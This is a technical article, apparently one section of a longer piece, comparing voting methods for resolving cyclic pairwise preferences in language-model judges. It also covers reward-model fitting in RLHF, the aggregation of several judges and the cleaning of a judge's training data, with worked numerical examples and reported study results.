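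Guan and Du redrew every knockout bracket at random five times to measure the effect of the draw. On 93 competition mathematics problems, accuracy ranged from 53.8% to 58.1% for answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 36.6% to 40.9% for GPT-5.2's. That 4.3-point range was at least as large as the knockout's lead over its closest rival using the same verifiers, a method in which they approved or rejected each answer separately. The lead was 4.3 points for Gemini and 3.2 for GPT-5.2. Guan and Du's claim that the variation is small relative to the differences between methods holds up better on a test of whether chess moves are legal, where GPT-5.2's lead was 8 points and the range 2.7.

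Accuracy also understates how much the draw matters, because two brackets can select different answers that are both right or both wrong. Guan and Du attribute the small effect to most problems having several correct candidates, so when one was eliminated early, others remained in the bracket. A choice between three job applicants or three policies doesn't come with several correct answers.

The elimination format made little difference. With GPT-5.2, letting each answer lose twice before it dropped out raised accuracy on the chess-legality test from 70.0% to 72.3%, but lowered the average score on a test of choosing strong chess moves from 1.98 to 1.91 pawns.

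Guan and Du also found that 89% to 98% of triples were transitive. But they measured this for each verifier separately, whereas a vote among the five decides each match. Such a vote can cycle even when each verifier is consistent, as in Condorcet's paradox, so the actual matches could cycle more often.

### One cycle, several methods

Suppose the tester has measured the same model's preferences exactly, averaging over both orders, and found that it prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 65% of the time, and C to A 55% of the time. Several methods can settle the cycle using these rates, but they give different results.

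*p-orderings* (2025) describes ranked pairs, a voting method that takes head-to-head results from largest margin to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. Here it accepts A over B, then B over C, and rejects C over A, so the ranking is A, B, C. The Schulze method compares chains of wins, where a chain is as strong as its weakest win. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 65%, more than C's direct 55% win over A, so A comes out ahead again. The two methods always agree on three options but can differ on four or more.

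The argument for A is that it comes closest to being a Condorcet winner. It needs only five more points against C, while C needs 15 against B and B needs 20 against A. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) states this idea as an axiom about how far each option is from beating all the others, and proves that any rule satisfying it must choose the option with the smallest loss in a three-way cycle.

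The Kemeny–Young method chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise answers. With 100 answers per pair, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 120 of the 300 answers. The ranking C, A, B is next best and contradicts 140. Kemeny–Young therefore also picks A.

One method is to choose the option with the highest **average win rate**, which is the Borda score for pairwise data. A averages 57.5%, B 47.5% and C 45%, so A wins. If every pair has the same number of answers, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options in the same order.

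The Copeland rule gives each option one point for every rival it beats, regardless of the margin. In a three-option cycle, each option beats one rival, so all three tie.

The **maximal lottery** gives each option a probability instead of choosing one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* defines it through a game in which two players each name an option and the payoff is the margin between them. The maximal lottery is the mix of options that no opponent can beat on average. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B by 40 points, B beats C by 30 and C beats A by 10, so the lottery gives A 30/80 = 37.5%, B 10/80 = 12.5% and C 40/80 = 50%.

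C gets the highest probability despite having the lowest win rate. It loses only to B, and the lottery seldom draws B because B loses so heavily to A, so C is fairly safe. One can check the result by comparing each option with one drawn at random from the lottery. B, for example, wins 0.375 × 30% + 0.125 × 50% + 0.5 × 65% = 50% of the time, and so do A and C.

The methods also differ in how they handle near-duplicates, which are common when the options are answers sampled from one model. If we add two near-copies of C that match C's rates against A and B and split evenly with C and each other, A's average win rate falls to 51.25%, because it now loses narrowly to three options, and B's rises to 56.25%, because it now beats three. The highest average therefore moves from A to B, although neither has changed. Ranked pairs still picks A, and the lottery divides C's 50% among the copies.

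The table adds a third case, in which A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, and there is no cycle.

| Method | The cycle | The cycle plus two near-copies of C | A wins narrowly, B beats C 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | Whichever enters last | Depends on the draw | A |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | A | A | A |
| Kemeny–Young | A | A | A |
| Average win rate, Bradley–Terry | A | B | B |
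| Counting victories | Three-way tie | B | A |
| Maximal lottery | A 37.5%, B 12.5%, C 50% | A 37.5%, B 12.5%, the three Cs 50% together | A |

### When to prefer each method

Dropping the weakest link is a good default when someone needs one option now and the margins are reliable. It picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, and adding near-copies of an option doesn't distort the result. But the tester has to identify the weakest link correctly, and needs about 370 answers per pair to have an 80% chance of telling a 55% rate from a 65% rate. With 60 answers per pair, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of about 9 points, so the tester could easily drop the wrong judgment.

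Any extra answers should go first to the comparison with the narrowest majority. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the narrowest majority is the 55% for C over A. If more answers lower that figure to 48%, the cycle disappears and A is the Condorcet winner. If it stays at 55%, ranked pairs still picks A.

The average win rate suits a judge that plausibly has a single ranking but gives noisy answers. It uses all the answers about an option, so it needs fewer answers per pair, and it works when the tester has asked about only some of the pairs. However, the result depends on which other options are in the set.

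Counting pairwise wins makes sense when the direction of a preference is reliable but its strength isn't, as with answers collected at temperature 0. Ties are common when there are few options, so the rule needs a second method to break them.

The maximal lottery is better for a choice that recurs many times, such as which of three styles a chatbot should use with different users. For a single important decision, few people would accept a draw that gives half the probability to the option with the lowest win rate. The lottery's probabilities can also change sharply when a win rate crosses 50%. If C beats A 49% of the time, A gets 100%. At 51%, A gets 42%, B 3% and C 56%. A tester would need a very large sample to know which side of 50% a rate this close is on.

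### How scoring can lose a winner the model found

The third column of the table shows that ranking by win rate can fail even without a cycle. A beats each rival 55% of the time, so its average is 55%. B loses to A but beats C 95% of the time, so its average is (45 + 95)/2 = 70%, and it ranks first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model also puts B first, and the mistake is harder to notice because the fitted scores predict that B would beat A 61% of the time, when the language model actually picked B in 45% of those comparisons.

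Rates like these violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as B does. Before choosing a method, the tester should therefore check whether position bias or an odd wording has weakened A's lead over C. If the rates hold up, A can be chosen because it wins every direct comparison. However, B nearly ties A and beats C far more often than A does, which matters if the winner will be compared with more options like C.

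Smoother versions of other methods can also score another option above the Condorcet winner. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) developed scores that approximate membership in a set of winners and can be used in training. In a counterexample to these scores, A beats B and C 50.1% of the time each and B beats C 90% of the time. B scores higher than A, even though the win rates are known exactly.

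The same failure affects the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model, usually of the Bradley–Terry type, to people's pairwise choices and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 2,048 simulated choices between colours. The simulated people had the preferences of its five-person example, in which a majority ranks blue first but red has the higher Borda score. Standard training produced a model that almost always answered red, but when green was removed from the options, it produced a model that answered blue. A training method that approximates the maximal lottery produced models that answered blue in both cases.

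The experiment also included a perfect three-way cycle. The model trained with the lottery method named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with the standard method always answered green. The data did not favour green, so that result must have come from chance in the training run. These were one-word answers to a single prompt, so they show the mechanism clearly but give little evidence of how large the effect would be in a real chatbot.

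Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer a simple repair. Before fitting the reward model, the developer replaces all the answers about a pair with one verdict, the majority's. In the example, A then has two wins, B one and C none, and the reward model ranks A first. Xiao and colleagues prove that this amounts to the Copeland rule, so a Condorcet winner always gets the highest score. (An option that never loses has no finite Bradley–Terry score, so in practice the fit needs a penalty on large scores. The penalty doesn't change the order when every pair counts equally.)

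They also argue that ordinary training often does this already, because most data sets contain at most one label per pair. But this only guarantees that the reward model finds the winner according to the labels it received. With one label per pair and the rates above, A, the true Condorcet winner, beats both rivals 30% of the time, B does so 43% of the time, and a cycle appears 25% of the time. Reducing each pair to a verdict helps only if the verdict rests on enough answers, which means hundreds for a 55% rate.

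### Reporting a tie or returning the choice

If the three links of a cycle are about equally strong, say 68%, 70% and 69%, any method that picks one option relies on a difference of a point or two. It is more accurate to report the three options as tied and give the rates.

With more options, the tester needs a rule for which ones belong in the tie. Alqithami describes two. The top cycle contains every option that can reach every other through a chain of wins. The uncovered set, which is often smaller, leaves out an option X if some other option beats both X and everything X beats. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. All four are in the top cycle because A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. The uncovered set is A, B and D. It leaves out C because B beats both C and D, the only option that C beats. When there is a Condorcet winner, both sets contain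 only that option.

These sets are hard to recover from sparse data. In Alqithami's simulations with 24 options, the best version of the method found the exact uncovered set in only 1.16% of cases, although its answers overlapped substantially with the true set. A single missing pair can also change the result. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, but A and C haven't been compared. If A beats C, A wins alone, but if C beats A, all three tie. Asking about every pair in a shortlist of a few options is much safer.

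The tester shouldn't rely on the model to declare a tie. Dickerson and colleagues repeated a simpler kidney experiment with a third answer, "Flip a coin". People chose it in nearly every scenario, but the models rarely did, and DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B never did. Other wordings, including "I need more information", made little difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most indecisive model, but still far less indecisive than people.

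Training made models more likely to give undecided answers but didn't teach them when to do so. After Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, more than 60% of the models' undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice. The models also made a choice in more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. These are older or smaller models, and newer ones may do better. Win rates still detect ties more reliably, since they show a split that a single answer can't.

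Returning the choice to people is most appropriate when the cycle comes from their own ballots or when the stakes are high, as in the kidney cases. The three voters in Condorcet's paradox have no majority favourite, so a model that names one makes a decision the ballots don't support. It can instead report the cycle and the margins, and ask the group how to break the tie. In a high-stakes case, if the model's cycle persists under new wordings and in both orders, the person responsible should see all the tied options and the reasons for each.

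### Combining several judges

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines the judgments of several models to reduce cycles before choosing an option. The method adds up the models' votes on each pair, then tries to remove the set of judgments with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycles. This is the Kemeny–Young objective. An exact solution takes too long when there are many options, so the method uses a fast approximation. The winner is the option that can reach the most others through chains of the remaining wins.

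The 2024 preprint *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* reports that when GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, its judgments contained at least one cycle for 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the competition questions in MATH. Ten answers form 120 triples, so if cycles were scattered at random, fewer than 1% of triples would need to be cyclic to produce the 64%. Many of the ten answers were probably equally correct, so GPT-4o had no basis for choosing between them.

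In a test of the method, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question in five benchmarks, and three small judges (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) selected one answer per question. The table shows the average score of the selected answers and, for comparison, the average when Qwen2-72B was the only judge.

| Selection method | Cycles left in | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B alone | 52.04 | 53.33 |
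| Mistral-7B alone | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2-7B alone | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| Qwen2-72B alone | 53.07 | 55.02 |
| Three small judges combined | 54.87 | 56.05 |

Picking one of the ten answers at random scored 51.29, and choosing the answer with the most pairwise votes from the three small judges scored 53.73. Removing cycles added 1.2 points to the combined judges' score, with gains on all five benchmarks. Their 1.5-point gain on HumanEval amounts to two or three of its 164 problems. The gain was larger when Qwen2-72B judged alone, but it came almost entirely from HumanEval, where the score rose from 60.97 to 68.90. Qwen2-72B gained less than one point on each of the other four benchmarks.

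These gains also depend on how the method treats the cycles it leaves in. It scores each option by how many others it can reach. All members of a cycle can reach each other, so they tie, and the method breaks ties by a fixed order. If the versions without cycle removal ranked answers this way, part of the gain comes from replacing an arbitrary tie-break with one that uses the margins. Average win rate or ranked pairs might then do as well without a separate step to remove cycles.

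Hu and colleagues also used the method to rank 30 chatbots. With four larger judges, removing cycles raised the correlation with AlpacaEval's own ranking from 0.707 to 0.725. AlpacaEval's ranking also comes from a language-model judge, so the increase is only indirect evidence of closer agreement with people.

The method provably recovers the true order with near certainty as judges are added, if a true order exists and each judge gets each pair wrong independently and less than half the time. Judges that share a preference for long answers or for the first position don't make independent errors, and adding more of them will strengthen the shared mistake. Pooling judgments can even create cycles, as in Condorcet's paradox, and the method then has to discard one of three equally strong judgments.

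### Cleaning a judge's training data

The other method changes the judge itself. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ELSPR*, start from the idea that judges learn cycles from ambiguous training examples. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare pairs of answers from 14 chatbots to AlpacaEval's questions, with each pair shown in both orders. They then looked for groups of answers in which each could reach every other through a chain of wins or ties. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the comparisons that contradicted the ranking, keeping about 80% of the data. For each of AlpacaEval's five datasets, they trained one copy of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on all the data and another on the cleaned data. They tested the ten judges on answers from seven other chatbots.

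The 2025 preprint *ELSPR* reports that cleaning reduced non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50%. These figures are much higher than the cycle rates in other studies because they measure the share of answers that belong to a group linked by a cycle. A single odd judgment can put every answer in such a group. If seven answers are in perfect order except that the last beats the first, all seven form a group, so the measure is 100%, while the cycle rate is 5 out of 35 triples, or 14%. Groups that contain ties also count, unless every pair in them is tied.

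Agreement with human choices rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If Yu and colleagues used all of AlpacaEval's roughly 2,500 human-labelled comparisons, the gain is about 15 comparisons, less than the standard error of a single agreement rate. There was little room for improvement, since the human annotators agreed with each other about 66% of the time.

In the published version, human annotators agreed with each other 34.4% of the time on the comparisons that the cleaning discarded and 52.6% of the time on those it kept. The model matched the human choice on 51.2% of the discarded comparisons and 80.6% of the others. The discarded judgments were therefore mostly close calls or mistakes, which fits the finding that cycles cluster among options of similar quality.

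### Better choices or only tidier ones?

Any method that turns pairwise judgments into a ranking eliminates cycles, because a ranking cannot contain them. The absence of cycles is therefore not evidence that the ranking is accurate. Testing accuracy requires an outside standard, such as correct answers or human choices that the method did not use.

By that standard, the gains are small. Removing cycles raised the combined judges' score by 1.2 points out of 100. Cleaning the training data lowered measured non-transitivity by almost 14 points but raised agreement with humans by only 0.6. Gupta and Kumar's repaired rankings of news summaries were, on average, no closer to the human ranking than the originals.

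Discarding a judgment to break a cycle can make choices more accurate when the cycle comes from noise, because the other comparisons then contain information about which judgment is wrong. Combining judges and collecting more answers per pair both use that information. When the cycle comes from a position bias that all the judges share, discarding a judgment leaves the bias in place and removes a visible sign of it. When the cycle comes from a real conflict between criteria, the discarded judgment was as sound as the two that remain, and the resulting ranking hides a trade-off that someone should have decided.

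A tester can find out which of these applies by keeping the original judgments, scoring the choices made before and after removing cycles against the same outside standard, and looking separately at the cases where the two choices differ. If removing cycles changes the choice in 5% of cases, overall accuracy can move by at most 5 points, and comparing only those cases will show much more clearly whether the new choices are better.
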